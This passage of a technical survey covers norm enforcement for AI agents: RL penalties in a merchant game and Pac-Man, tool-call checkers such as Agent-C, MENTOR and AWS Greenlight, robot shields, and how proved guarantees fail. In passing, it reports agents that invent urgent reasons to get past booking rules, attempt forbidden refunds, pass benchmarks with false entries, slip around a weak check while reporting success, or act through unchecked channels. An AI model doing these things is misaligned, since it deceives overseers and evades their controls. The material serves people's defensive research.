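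The calculation assumes that the merchant loses only one step's reward by taking wood. But under the paper's definitions, a broken "always" formula stays false for the rest of the episode, so the merchant would lose more and an r above 22.0 would already deter it. The conclusion still holds, because the merchant can also make a few pointless escape attempts before it moves on, which benefits it whenever r is above 21.6.

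Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method with a normative restraining bolt, which specifies violations and subtracts points when one occurs. In the example, the merchant now loses r points when it takes wood and gains none for passing the time. Any penalty above 103.1, however large, makes lawful trading the best option.

They also reset the automaton after each violation, because a violation specification of the form F φ stays true once it becomes true, and the next violation would otherwise go undetected. To handle permissions, they add a second formula that cancels the penalty when an exception applies. For example, if the penalty for taking wood is 100 points but a merchant without wood may take some, the second formula gives the merchant the 100 points back.

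Separate penalties also solve the problem that a single merged formula could not. The merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. When it had to pass through one dangerous area, the trained merchant gave up its goods and then avoided the next area. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area, because it would already have lost the points at the first violation.

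### What the optimal policy guarantees

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues worked out what an agent achieves if it learns such penalties perfectly. They treat each norm as a separate objective. For norm i, the expected discounted number of violations under policy π, starting from state s, is

Cᵢ(π, s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · vᵢ(t)]

where vᵢ(t) is 1 if the agent breaks norm i at step t and 0 otherwise. A policy is maximally compliant if it is optimal for every norm's objective from every state, and their theorem states that such a policy minimises Cᵢ for every norm. This follows almost directly from the definition. The harder question is whether such a policy exists, and they prove that it does if every state offers at least one action that is optimal for all the norms at once.

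Because of the discount, minimising Cᵢ does not always minimise the number of violations. With γ = 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while violations at steps 10 and 11 together count as 0.66. A maximally compliant agent would therefore choose the two later violations over the immediate one.

The condition fails when norms conflict, for example when the merchant must reach the market before sunset but can get there only through a dangerous area. The designer then ranks the norms, and the method compares policies lexicographically by their Cᵢ values, with the agent's own goal last. A policy that is optimal under this ordering always exists.

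The method converts the ranking into penalties that a learning algorithm can use. It first finds every policy that is optimal under some set of penalties, then uses linear programming to find the smallest penalties under which the correctly ranked policy is best. Any policy that maximises the agent's total reward under these penalties provably respects the ranking.

In the merchant example, the penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though reaching the market has priority. A penalty has to exceed what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, and that gain can be small even when the norm is important.

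The penalty needed also depends on the environment. Suppose a report is worth 100 points to the records agent, γ is 0.9, no data arrive unrequested, and the agent loses r points for each step at which it holds data without an order. If the court grants every request, a penalty of about 3 is enough to make lawful behaviour the best option. If the court grants only one request in five, the penalty has to be about 11. An agent trained with a penalty of 5 would learn to obey Norm 1 in the first case and to break it in the second.

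The exact computation is slow and uses a lot of memory, because the number of candidate policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. For the merchant's two norms, it took about two and a half hours and nearly 256 GB of memory.

### Learning norms in Pac-Man

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, moved the method to neural networks, which can handle far more states. They tested it in a version of Pac-Man with two ghosts and a maximum score of 1,795. Pac-Man can eat a ghost for 200 points for a short time after taking a "power pellet". The main norms were:

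- Vegan: never eat a ghost.
- Hungry: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- Lose a turn: after eating a ghost, stop for one step.

The norms "vegan" and "hungry" conflict, and "hungry" has priority. "Lose a turn" is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The network received 83 facts about the game along with the state of each norm's automaton. The researchers used the learning algorithms DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. They trained 20 policies for each combination and tested each policy on 10,000 games.

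| Norms | Algorithm | "Hungry" violations per game | "Vegan" violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| Vegan | DQN | | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan, lose a turn | PPO | 0.033 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

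The PPO agent handled the conflict well, eating about one ghost per game, the minimum that satisfies "hungry" in a game that gets past 100 points. In 5.6 percent of games it ate more than one. Both algorithms violated the vegan norm less often than two earlier deep-learning methods, which had 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game. Those methods needed a model of the environment but fewer training steps.

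The DQN agents did badly when the norms conflicted. They broke "hungry" in about 41 percent of games and ate a ghost in at most 9 percent, which suggests that in at least half of the games Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. Those games ended before the deadline for "hungry", so the agents complied with both norms by playing poorly.

When the network was trained on screen images instead of facts, it still learned the vegan norm, with 0.0009 violations per game. Training failed for combinations in which "hungry" conflicted with a ban on eating ghosts. The penalty for staying hungry arrives long after the missed opportunity, so the network has trouble connecting the two. Even in the image version, a separate function supplied the true-or-false labels for the automata.

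#### Why strict priority was abandoned

The 2026 version no longer ranks norms strictly. Neufeld and colleagues explain why with the example of a self-driving car whose highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so under a strict ranking the car would never leave.

They instead give each policy a score that adds up its game performance and its compliance with each norm. Compliance with a norm of rank w counts bʷ times as much as game performance, and more important norms have higher ranks. As b grows, the score approaches a strict ranking. In a test with "hungry" and a norm that permits eating only blue ghosts, raising b led to slightly fewer violations of "hungry" but many more of the other norm. The main experiments used b = 10.

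#### Which guarantees were lost

Computing the exact penalties was not feasible for Pac-Man, so for each set of norms, the researchers tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five policies with each, and kept the combination with the best score. In the merchant game, this search found different penalties from the exact method but led to the same behaviour. In general, though, the search does not guarantee that the chosen combination is the best possible, or that the resulting policy respects any ranking.

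The theorem about discounted violations still describes the optimal policy, but a neural network may not find it. The two algorithms in the table's "hungry, vegan" rows trained with the same penalties, so they had the same optimal policies. Yet one broke "hungry" eleven times as often as the other, so at least one of them ended up far from the optimum.

### Which guarantee to rely on

A shield's guarantee holds at every step from the start of training, however badly the agent has learned. Under penalties, an agent usually has to break a norm before it can learn that doing so is penalised, and the theorem about the optimal policy does not limit violations while the agent is learning. A shield can also prevent violations that penalties leave after training. Pac-Man can eat a ghost only after taking a power pellet, so a shield that kept it away from power pellets would reduce violations of the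 vegan norm to zero. The best penalised agents that learned from game facts still ate a ghost about once in 200 games.

A shield needs a correct model of the environment and has to stay in place. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that when a shield replaces an agent's unsafe choices, the agent may keep making them after training because it never experiences their consequences. If someone removes the shield to save computing time, the agent may break the norm immediately. Whatever compliance a penalised agent learns is part of its policy, and it can learn this without a model of the environment.

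Penalties also work where blocking would prevent the agent from doing its task well. A shield for "hungry" and "vegan" together, for example, would have to stop Pac-Man before it reached 100 points. A designer can combine the methods by using a shield for norms that the agent can always keep and penalties for violations of the others. The records agent could have a shield for G(collect → authorised) and a penalty for each step at which it keeps unrequested data.

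## Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

An agent that runs on a language model acts through tools, which are programs that look up an order, book a flight or change a record. The model only writes text. When the text contains a tool call, other software reads the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's next input. A checker that inspects the call after the software reads it and before the tool runs can stop the call before it has any effect.

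Tool calls are also easy to check because they have a fixed format. The records agent can collect personal data only with a call such as collect(file = 1024), so a checker can test that call against G(collect → authorised) without interpreting prose. The list of calls and results so far serves as the trace. These checks do not cover the agent's replies to its user, which are not tool calls.

Checking every call matters because small error rates add up over a long task. In *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), says that an agent with a 0.1 percent error rate has about a 35 percent chance of success over 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 37 percent.

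### One tool call under Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call against rules about the order of calls. In one test case, a shop's policy requires its customer-service agent to confirm a customer's identity, by email address or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. A customer asks to return a digital camera and gives an order number. When a language model called DynaGuard judged each call in one test, the agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details without confirming the customer's identity.

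Agent-C handles the same request in four steps.

1. **The rule.** A developer writes the policy in a small rule language. Before the agent calls *get_order_details*, it must have called *find_user_id_by_email*. That call must have found a user, and the order must exist and belong to that user. Without these conditions on the data, the rule is ¬get_order_details W find_user_id_by_email in LTL.

2. **The solver query.** Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, where Tₜ is the tool that the agent calls at step t:

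   ∀t (Tₜ = get_order_details → ∃t′ < t (Tₜ′ = find_user_id_by_email ∧ the conditions on the data))

It adds the calls made so far and the proposed call as facts, and passes everything to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas about numbers, text and other data can all be true together. The solver checks whether the trace can continue and end in a way that satisfies every rule.

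3. **Rejection.** The order lookup would be the first call in the trace, so there is no earlier step at which the agent could have identified the customer. No later call can change that. The solver finds the formulas unsatisfiable, and the tool does not run. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver finds a solution, so it also rejects a call when the solver runs out of time.

4. **Regeneration.** Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If Agent-C has access to the probabilities of the next token, it returns to the point where the model began to write the tool's name and lets it choose again, with a penalty on the rejected choice. Companies that sell access to closed models usually do not reveal all these probabilities, so Agent-C sends those models the whole prompt again. In the example, the model now identifies the customer first.

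Returning to an earlier token takes less computation than prompting again. With the model Qwen3-8B, it saved up to 40 percent of the input tokens and 54 percent of the output tokens.

The rule printed in the paper is stricter than the shop's policy. It accepts only identification by email, so it would block the lookup if a customer gave a name and zip code instead.

#### What the theorem covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that after every call Agent-C allows, the run can still finish without breaking a rule. They also prove that every run that ends normally obeys all the rules. They assume that no other program changes the tools' data during the run.

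Agent-C's rules can also require a later call, such as closing a file after opening it. If the model stops before making that call, the run ends with an error, and the theorem does not cover that run.

The solver tests for consistency, which is weaker than realisability. Suppose the records agent must delete any data it collects but may delete it only after a supervisor approves. Agent-C would let the agent collect data because the supervisor approves in at least one possible continuation. If the supervisor then refuses, the agent can no longer comply. Synthesis treats the supervisor as an opponent and would find this problem before the agent collected anything.

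### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. *Conformance* is the share of runs that obey the policy, and *utility* is the share that obey it and complete the task. The models all date from 2025.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
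|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| | airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| | airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| | airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | retail | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| | airline | 34.7% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100 percent in every case. Utility rose most for the weaker models, which often broke the policy without it. Even so, no model completed more than 44 percent of the airline tasks, because a model can follow every rule and still fail to find the right flight.

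For each domain, the team also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. In one retail task, a customer wants a refund paid into a PayPal account, although the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make this payment even though its instructions contained the rule. Across the 17 forbidden retail requests, the model obeyed the policy on four and completed the harmful action on five without Agent-C, but obeyed the policy on all 17 with it. The 77.4 percent conformance rate reported in the abstract for Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C is an average over both the forbidden requests and the ordinary tasks.

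The checks increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds. In a further test, Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules from the policy text. Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and utility with these rules as with the handwritten ones, although Sonnet's version contained some unnecessary checks.

### MENTOR's travel-booking example

An agent can get stuck if a checker blocks its calls without suggesting an alternative. In one test in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a user wanted to fly business class on a short route but gave no urgent reason, so the company's manual allowed only economy. A rule-based checker called AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and five runs ended without any flight. Agents without a checker often invented an urgent reason. In another test, a checker called DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a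 row, including simple lookups, because it misread the manual.

MENTOR is a shield that also advises the agent what to do next. The paper's running example has a manual with three rules:

- P1: Check the distance before any booking.
- P2: Do not book a flight for less than 500 km.
- P3: Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

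#### Building the shield

MENTOR first translates the manual into formulas. One language model writes them, and another writes test traces and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares the formulas' verdicts with these labels, and a third model settles any remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the test traces doesn't prove the translation correct. With shortened names, the temporal formulas are:

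- P1: ¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance
- P2: G(short_distance → G ¬book_flight)
- The user's request: F booking_confirmed

The shield tracks these formulas separately for each route. Otherwise, checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago would also permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

An algorithm turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. It then computes a strategy template, which marks *unsafe* and *progressing* calls at each position. Before the distance check, both kinds of booking are unsafe, as is ending the task, and only the distance check is progressing. If the distance is at least 500 km, a booking becomes progressing, but ending the task remains unsafe until the airline or railway confirms the booking.

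In the paper, a tool call is safe if a compliant way to finish the task still exists after it. A stronger guarantee is impossible here because every booking attempt could fail.

The template covers only the choice of tool, while P3 concerns one of the tool's arguments. MENTOR therefore uses an SMT solver to check a separate condition on flight bookings:

class = business → business_allowed

The value of *business_allowed* depends on what has happened so far. It is false here because the user gave no urgent reason.

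#### Running the shield

Requests and some tool results are in ordinary language, so MENTOR uses another language model to label them. Before the first call, this labeller turns the user's request into a record with the route, the class and the entry "urgent = false". When the distance tool returns prose, the labeller picks one of a few fixed labels, such as "at least 500 km". The rest of the check is deterministic but relies on these labels.

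The example then proceeds as follows:

| Step | Agent's call | Verdict | Advice to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | book a train | blocked under P1 | check the distance first |
| 2 | book a flight | blocked under P1 | check the distance first |
| 3 | check the distance | allowed, and the result is 700 km | a booking is still due |
| 4 | book a business-class flight | blocked under P3 | book the same flight in economy |
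| 5 | book an economy flight | allowed, and the booking succeeds | none, since the task can now end |

For step 4, the solver looks for argument values that satisfy the rules and finds "economy". The agent therefore receives a complete call it can use, along with the sentence from the manual that it was about to violate.

MENTOR can deliver its advice in two ways. The *prompt shield* works with any model and adds the advice as text to the result of the call. The *token shield* needs access to next-token probabilities. It gives zero probability to tokens that lead only to unsafe calls. For a token that continues a progressing call, it raises the probability from p to p + 0.5b, where b starts at 1 and grows each time the agent fails to make the progressing call. It then rescales all the probabilities. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because arguments that are allowed individually can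 form a forbidden combination.

The token shield can help when a model doesn't follow the prompt shield's recommendation. In one task, an agent must treat a patient with low magnesium and check the inventory before handing over any food. The small model Llama 3.1 8B tried to give the patient milk without checking. The prompt shield blocked the call and recommended an inventory check, but the model never made the check, and the patient went untreated. With the token shield, the model checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

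### MENTOR's results

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as solved only if all five runs succeeded. On two domains of the benchmark AgentOrca, the shares of solved tasks were:

| Model | Bank: no shield | Bank: prompt shield | Bank: token shield | Healthcare: no shield | Healthcare: prompt shield | Healthcare: token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 76% | 43% | 0% | 85% | 59% |
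| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 80% | 63% | 23% | 92% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33% | 80% | 67% | 15% | 82% | 74% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82% | 90% | 84% | 87% | 92% | 90% |

The shield made the three smaller models about as reliable on the bank tasks as Qwen3.6 27B was without a shield. It was much less help to Qwen3.6, which already solved most tasks.

The gains were smaller on MANTRA, a benchmark that the same group had built. Its four domains cover company operations, a game called Sneaky Sasquatch, and retail and airline tasks adapted from the successor to τ-bench. Two closed models used the prompt shield:

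| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini: no shield | GPT-5.4 mini: shield | Claude Haiku 4.5: no shield | Claude Haiku 4.5: shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors in this table range from 5 to 8 percentage points, so Haiku's gain of 3 points on retail tasks could easily be chance. Its single-run success rate on those tasks rose more, from 29 to 41 percent, so the shield helped in many runs but seldom in all five runs of a task. On airline tasks, the single-run rate stayed at 67 percent while the share of tasks solved in all five runs rose from 55 to 64 percent. The shield seems to have made Haiku more consistent on these tasks without making it more successful overall.

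Llama 3.1 8B scored higher in all four MANTRA domains with the token shield (30 to 57 percent) than without a shield (5 to 21 percent). But Qwen3.6 27B solved fewer of the retail tasks with the token shield (18 percent) than without any shield (21 percent).

The scores also depend on which model translates the manual into formulas. In a test on the operations tasks, where a task counted as solved only if all three runs succeeded, Qwen3 8B solved 64 percent of tasks with formulas written by Claude Opus 5 and 34 percent with formulas written by a Claude Sonnet model.

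#### When the benchmark is wrong

Anand and colleagues also tried SOP-Bench but left it out of their main results because its scoring program does not read the arguments of tool calls. In one domain, the agent must look up a patient's details, such as insurance status, and enter them when registering the patient. The simulated registration tool returns the correct stored answer whatever the agent enters, so an agent can enter false details and still pass.

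Of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 68 percent of Qwen3's and 48 percent of Llama 3.1's contained a registration that did not match the lookups. With MENTOR's prompt shield, no successful run had this fault, because one of the shield's rules compares the entries with the lookup results.

### Why Agent-C scores 100 percent and MENTOR does not

Agent-C's conformance score measures whether runs obey the formal rules that Agent-C enforces. The theorem guarantees this for every run that ends normally, so a score below 100 percent would have pointed to a bug or a false assumption. An agent that refused every request would also score 100 percent, so the utility figures are needed too.

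MENTOR's score also requires the agent to complete the task in all five runs, as judged by the benchmark's own checks. An error in translating the manual can therefore lower the score even if MENTOR enforces its formulas perfectly. To keep a stuck agent from running forever, MENTOR eventually lets it end a task with a duty unfinished, after 25 calls on MANTRA.

Agent-C's utility is closer to what MENTOR measures, but it is an average over single runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C had a utility of 80.5 percent on retail tasks. This could correspond to any score between 34 and 80.5 percent on MENTOR's measure, which counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds five times out of five. The score would be 34 percent (0.805⁵) if every task had the same chance of success, and 80.5 percent if Sonnet always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

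Nobody has yet compared Agent-C and MENTOR on the same tasks. Anand and colleagues say they could not include Agent-C because its developers had not released the code, although the Agent-C paper links to a repository. Agent-C is a general framework, and its tests involved conversations with simulated customers, while Anand and colleagues say MENTOR does not apply to settings that require interaction with people.

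### Robots that follow spoken or written commands

The same kind of check works for robots if their commands have a fixed format. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed a "safety chip" for robots that take their actions from a language model. It translated safety rules from English into LTL, blocked actions that would break them, and explained the violation to the model so it could choose another action.

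In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez use a shield that replaces an unsafe action instead of asking the model for a new one. The system controls a simulated four-legged robot. At each step, sensors report on the surroundings, and a person or a language model gives a command such as "move slowly". A separate language model translates the command into an action, and the shield sends the robot either that action or a replacement.

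An action consists of 17 bits, which encode the feet on the ground, the gait, the speed, and whether the robot turns, crouches or jumps. This allows 131,072 different actions. The sensor report has 20 bits, which cover the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and outside disturbances. Formulas about individual bits would be hard to read and slow to process, so Rodríguez and Sánchez extend LTL with comparisons between whole groups of bits. Their rules include:

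- G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)
- G(slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)
- G(battery < 2 → no jump)
- G(disturbance → F gait = walk)

If the robot is on slippery ground and the language model proposes speed 5, the shield has to change the action. It can do so because it receives the sensor report before choosing an action. The last rule is a liveness property, so the shield also has to track whether the robot still has to return to walking after a disturbance.

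The shield is built by synthesis, so its guarantee holds however the permitted sensor readings change, for example if the ground suddenly becomes slippery. Designers can restrict the readings with environment assumptions, such as a slope that changes by at most two levels per step. The guarantee does not depend on the language models, but it doesn't cover whether they encode the command correctly. If someone says "turn left" and the model encodes a right turn, the shield lets the robot turn right as long as no rule forbids it.

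Rodríguez and Sánchez report that the shield eliminated the unsafe behaviour in their simulation and added negligible delay. These results provide little evidence of how well a real robot's sensors would supply the facts the rules need.

### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a commercial service that checks the tool calls of AI agents. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a company sets it up. By default, Greenlight denies the agent access to every tool and network destination, and the company chooses which to allow. A language model drafts rules from sources such as procedures, security standards and records of earlier calls. Automated reasoning then checks the rules for conflicts and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the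 company can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked.

The approved rules run in a gateway or a sandbox outside the agent, where the agent cannot change them. Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to verify that its agents follow airline policies. The mortgage-technology company LoanLogics wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks.

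Greenlight checks one call at a time, but its rules can cover sequences. In *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, the analyst Frank Dickson says that a rule can depend on what has already happened in the task. Before the rules take effect, a solver also searches every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. This goes further than rules in Cedar, the language of an earlier AWS product. By this account, Greenlight could enforce a norm such as "collect no data before the court grants an order". But like any checker that only blocks calls, it could not make an agent fulfil a duty such as F report.

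Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Greenlight also identifies combinations of permissions that could let an agent take an unintended action. For instance, an agent that can read customer files and send data to outside addresses could leak those files, even if each permission seems harmless on its own.

Dickson notes several limits that AWS documents. The analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they have done, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". The permission check applies only to the gateway that the company specifies, and some questions end without a definite answer.

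Companies also have to state their rules precisely enough for a program to apply them. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst whom CBINEWS quotes, gives the example of a finance department's limit on refunds. A checker can enforce that limit, but a person still has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers.

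## What can make a proved plan break a norm in the world

Greenlight's proofs assume that an agent's tools correctly report what they have done, and every proof about a plan depends on similar assumptions. The statement "in model M, under assumptions E, plan P satisfies formula F" stays true whatever happens outside M. The plan can still break the norm if M leaves out an event, if a probability or a label is wrong, or if people change their behaviour because of the agent. It can also break the norm if the agent acts through a channel that nobody checks, or if the program that runs differs from the one in the proof. Even when none of this happens, the plan can break the norm if the norm was wrongly translated into F.

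### Events missing from the model

In the records agent's model, a court order stays in force once granted, but real courts can revoke orders. If a court revokes the order while the agent holds personal data, the agent immediately breaks Norm 1, even though its plan provably satisfies the norm as long as no data arrive before an order. The premise that orders stay in force is easy to overlook because it is built into the model and isn't in the list of assumptions.

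A cautious modeller could allow orders to be revoked at any time in the model. An agent that collects data could then never guarantee Norm 1, since a revocation might follow the collection. Modelling more behaviour than can occur in the world makes a proof safer to rely on, but it may leave no useful plan that provably satisfies the norm.

Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, use an SMT solver to search every permitted placement of obstacles and no-fly zones for one in which a drone violates its mission requirements. If the solver finds none, the result covers every permitted environment, which tests on sampled scenarios can't do. The researchers call this "bounded correctness" because it holds only within stated limits, such as a maximum number of obstacles. Their model contains a single drone, so the result doesn't cover a second drone crossing its path.

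Omissions are harder to notice when a language model writes the model of the system. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude to describe etcd's version of Raft, a procedure by which several computers agree on a shared record, it returned essentially the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with etcd. A description of ZooKeeper, another program for coordinating computers, stored received votes in a set, which kept outdated votes that the real program overwrites.

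Models that specialists maintain also contain errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating system, against the official formal description of RISC-V processors. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor description. A valid proof that relied on the faulty part could still have been wrong about real chips.

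*Igloo* (2020), a method for verifying distributed programs, relies on the assumption that the modelled environment includes every possible behaviour of the real one. Verifying the operating system as well would remove part of this assumption, but other parts, such as those about what an attacker can do, "cannot be eliminated through formal proofs".

### Probabilities that are slightly wrong

Small errors in a model's probabilities add up over a long plan. Suppose a planner proves that a 200-step plan has a 0.99 probability of complying, and the model's probabilities at each step are within 0.001 of the true ones in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

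To see what remains of the guarantee, imagine running the model and the world side by side. The two runs can be coupled so that, as long as they have agreed so far, they move to the same next state with probability at least 0.999. They therefore agree for all 200 steps with probability at least 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. Whenever they agree throughout, the plan complies in the world exactly when it complies in the model. This gives

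P(complies in the world) ≥ 0.99 − (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.81.

The real loss comes close to this limit if every outcome whose probability the model underestimates is a violation, and it is zero if the errors affect only harmless states. To keep the possible loss below 0.01, the error per step must be no more than about 0.00005. Such precision is rarely practical. For an action with two equally likely outcomes, estimating the probability to within 0.001 with 95 percent confidence takes about 960,000 trials, and estimating it to within 0.00005 takes about 384 million.

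#### Planning for the worst probabilities

The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume the worst probabilities within given intervals, and a planner can do the same with a robust Markov decision process:

V(s, q) = maxₐ min_P Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, q′)

Here P ranges over the distributions that fit the intervals. As before, s is a state of the model and q is a state of the norm's automaton.

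This can change the choice of plan as well as its score. The records agent can either keep requesting an order with its inbox open or close the inbox first. The table gives the probability that the agent both keeps Norm 1 and reports.

| What the planner knows | Keep requesting | Close the inbox first |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimates: the court grants 0.55 of requests, and a delivery follows 0.1 of actions | 0.92 | 0.90 |
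| Intervals: 0.3 to 0.8 for grants, 0.05 to 0.15 for deliveries | at least 0.74 | at least 0.85 |

A robust planner closes the inbox, which a planner using a single estimate for each probability leaves open. As with the shields, the guarantee of 0.85 holds only if the true probabilities lie within the intervals and the model lists every possible outcome, so it doesn't cover a revoked order.

#### Testing the finished plan

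A designer can also run the plan many times and count violations, without estimating the model's probabilities. If n independent runs contain no violation, then with 95 percent confidence the probability of a violation per run is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. About 300 runs without a violation therefore give an upper bound of 1 percent. Tests on the real system can also expose wrong labels and software bugs, if someone judges the runs correctly.

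The method becomes impractical for rare events, since establishing a failure-rate limit of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers an automated car that drives a million miles without an intervention by its test driver, and concludes that its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles. By the formula above, the confidence in that limit is about 63 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is three failures per million miles.

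### People who adapt to the agent

Test results are also reliable only if future conditions resemble those in the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people might drive more aggressively around automated cars once they get used to them, so the failure rate measured earlier might no longer hold.

The records agent has the same problem with its senders. If the court grants 70% of requests and senders deliver data after a tenth of all actions, the agent's plan keeps Norm 1 with probability 0.96. But if a sender who wants to get the office into trouble delivers data whenever the court refuses a request, the agent keeps the norm only if the court grants the first request, so the probability falls to 0.70. A sender who delivers after every action can keep the agent deleting data forever, so it never makes another request.

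Intervals based on past deliveries would not cover senders who react to the agent, because the earlier senders did not. Synthesis treats senders as opponents, which restores the guarantee for whatever the agent can still enforce. The agent can still guarantee Norm 2, but it can guarantee Norm 1 together with the reporting goal only if the office can stop early deliveries.

### Labels that are wrong

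In March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her more than five seconds before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, as another object and as a bicycle. Nobody had proved that the car obeyed any temporal formula, but a proof of G(pedestrian_ahead → brake) would not have saved her, because the formula held throughout if the label *pedestrian_ahead* never became true.

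Language-model agents depend on labels too, as when MENTOR's labeller reads the result of a tool call. If a labeller makes independent errors on 0.5 percent of calls, about 9.5 percent of 20-call tasks (1 − 0.995²⁰) will contain at least one error. Many of these errors are harmless. If the records agent overlooks a valid order, it only has to ask again, whereas mistaking a solicitor's letter for an order leads to unlawful collection. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one confusing document can cause several in the same task, and someone who knows the labeller's weaknesses can write a document to exploit them.

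Conformal prediction, which some translation tools use to detect doubtful formulas, can do the same for labels. For incoming letters, it works as follows:

1. Collect n letters whose true labels somebody has checked.
2. Give each letter a score that is high if the classifier considered its true label unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the permitted error rate.
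4. For a new letter, keep every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If new letters come from the same distribution as the checked ones, the labels kept for a new letter include its true label with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 checked letters and α = 0.005, the threshold is the 995th score. The records agent would collect data only if *authorised* is the one label kept.

This guarantee is an average over all letters. If one letter in 200 comes from a solicitor and looks like a court order, the method can miss the true label on every such letter and still be right 99.5 percent of the time. The guarantee also applies to one letter at a time, so over 20 letters the chance of at least one miss can be as high as 10 percent. Lowering α to 0.0005 reduces that limit to 1 percent, but the method then needs at least 1,999 checked letters to produce a threshold.

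### Actions outside the checked channel

A check on tool calls protects a norm only if the agent has no other way to act. If the records agent can also run general commands on the office's computer, it can open a file without calling *read*, and the norm's automaton never receives that step. The guarantee in *Containment Verification* (2026) requires no trust in the AI model or its training, but it explicitly assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the interface that the proof covers.

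Agents sometimes find ways around checks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which AI coding agents wrote security software and proofs of its correctness. In one failure, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

A verified operating system can close some of the other channels. The theorem about xv6 covers untrusted programs that run in a sandbox, where they can change only the files they inherit already open. These programs can still write to the console, so the theorem allows any console output from the moment a program starts until the machine is next switched off. The sandbox therefore would not enforce a norm about what appears on the screen.

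### Software that differs from the verified design

Engineers often verify a specification and then write the program separately. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes a distributed system whose program contained bugs that verifying the specification could not find. The developers found trace validation to be a systematic way of comparing the program with the specification. They recorded runs of the program and checked whether the specification allowed them, so the comparison covers only those runs.

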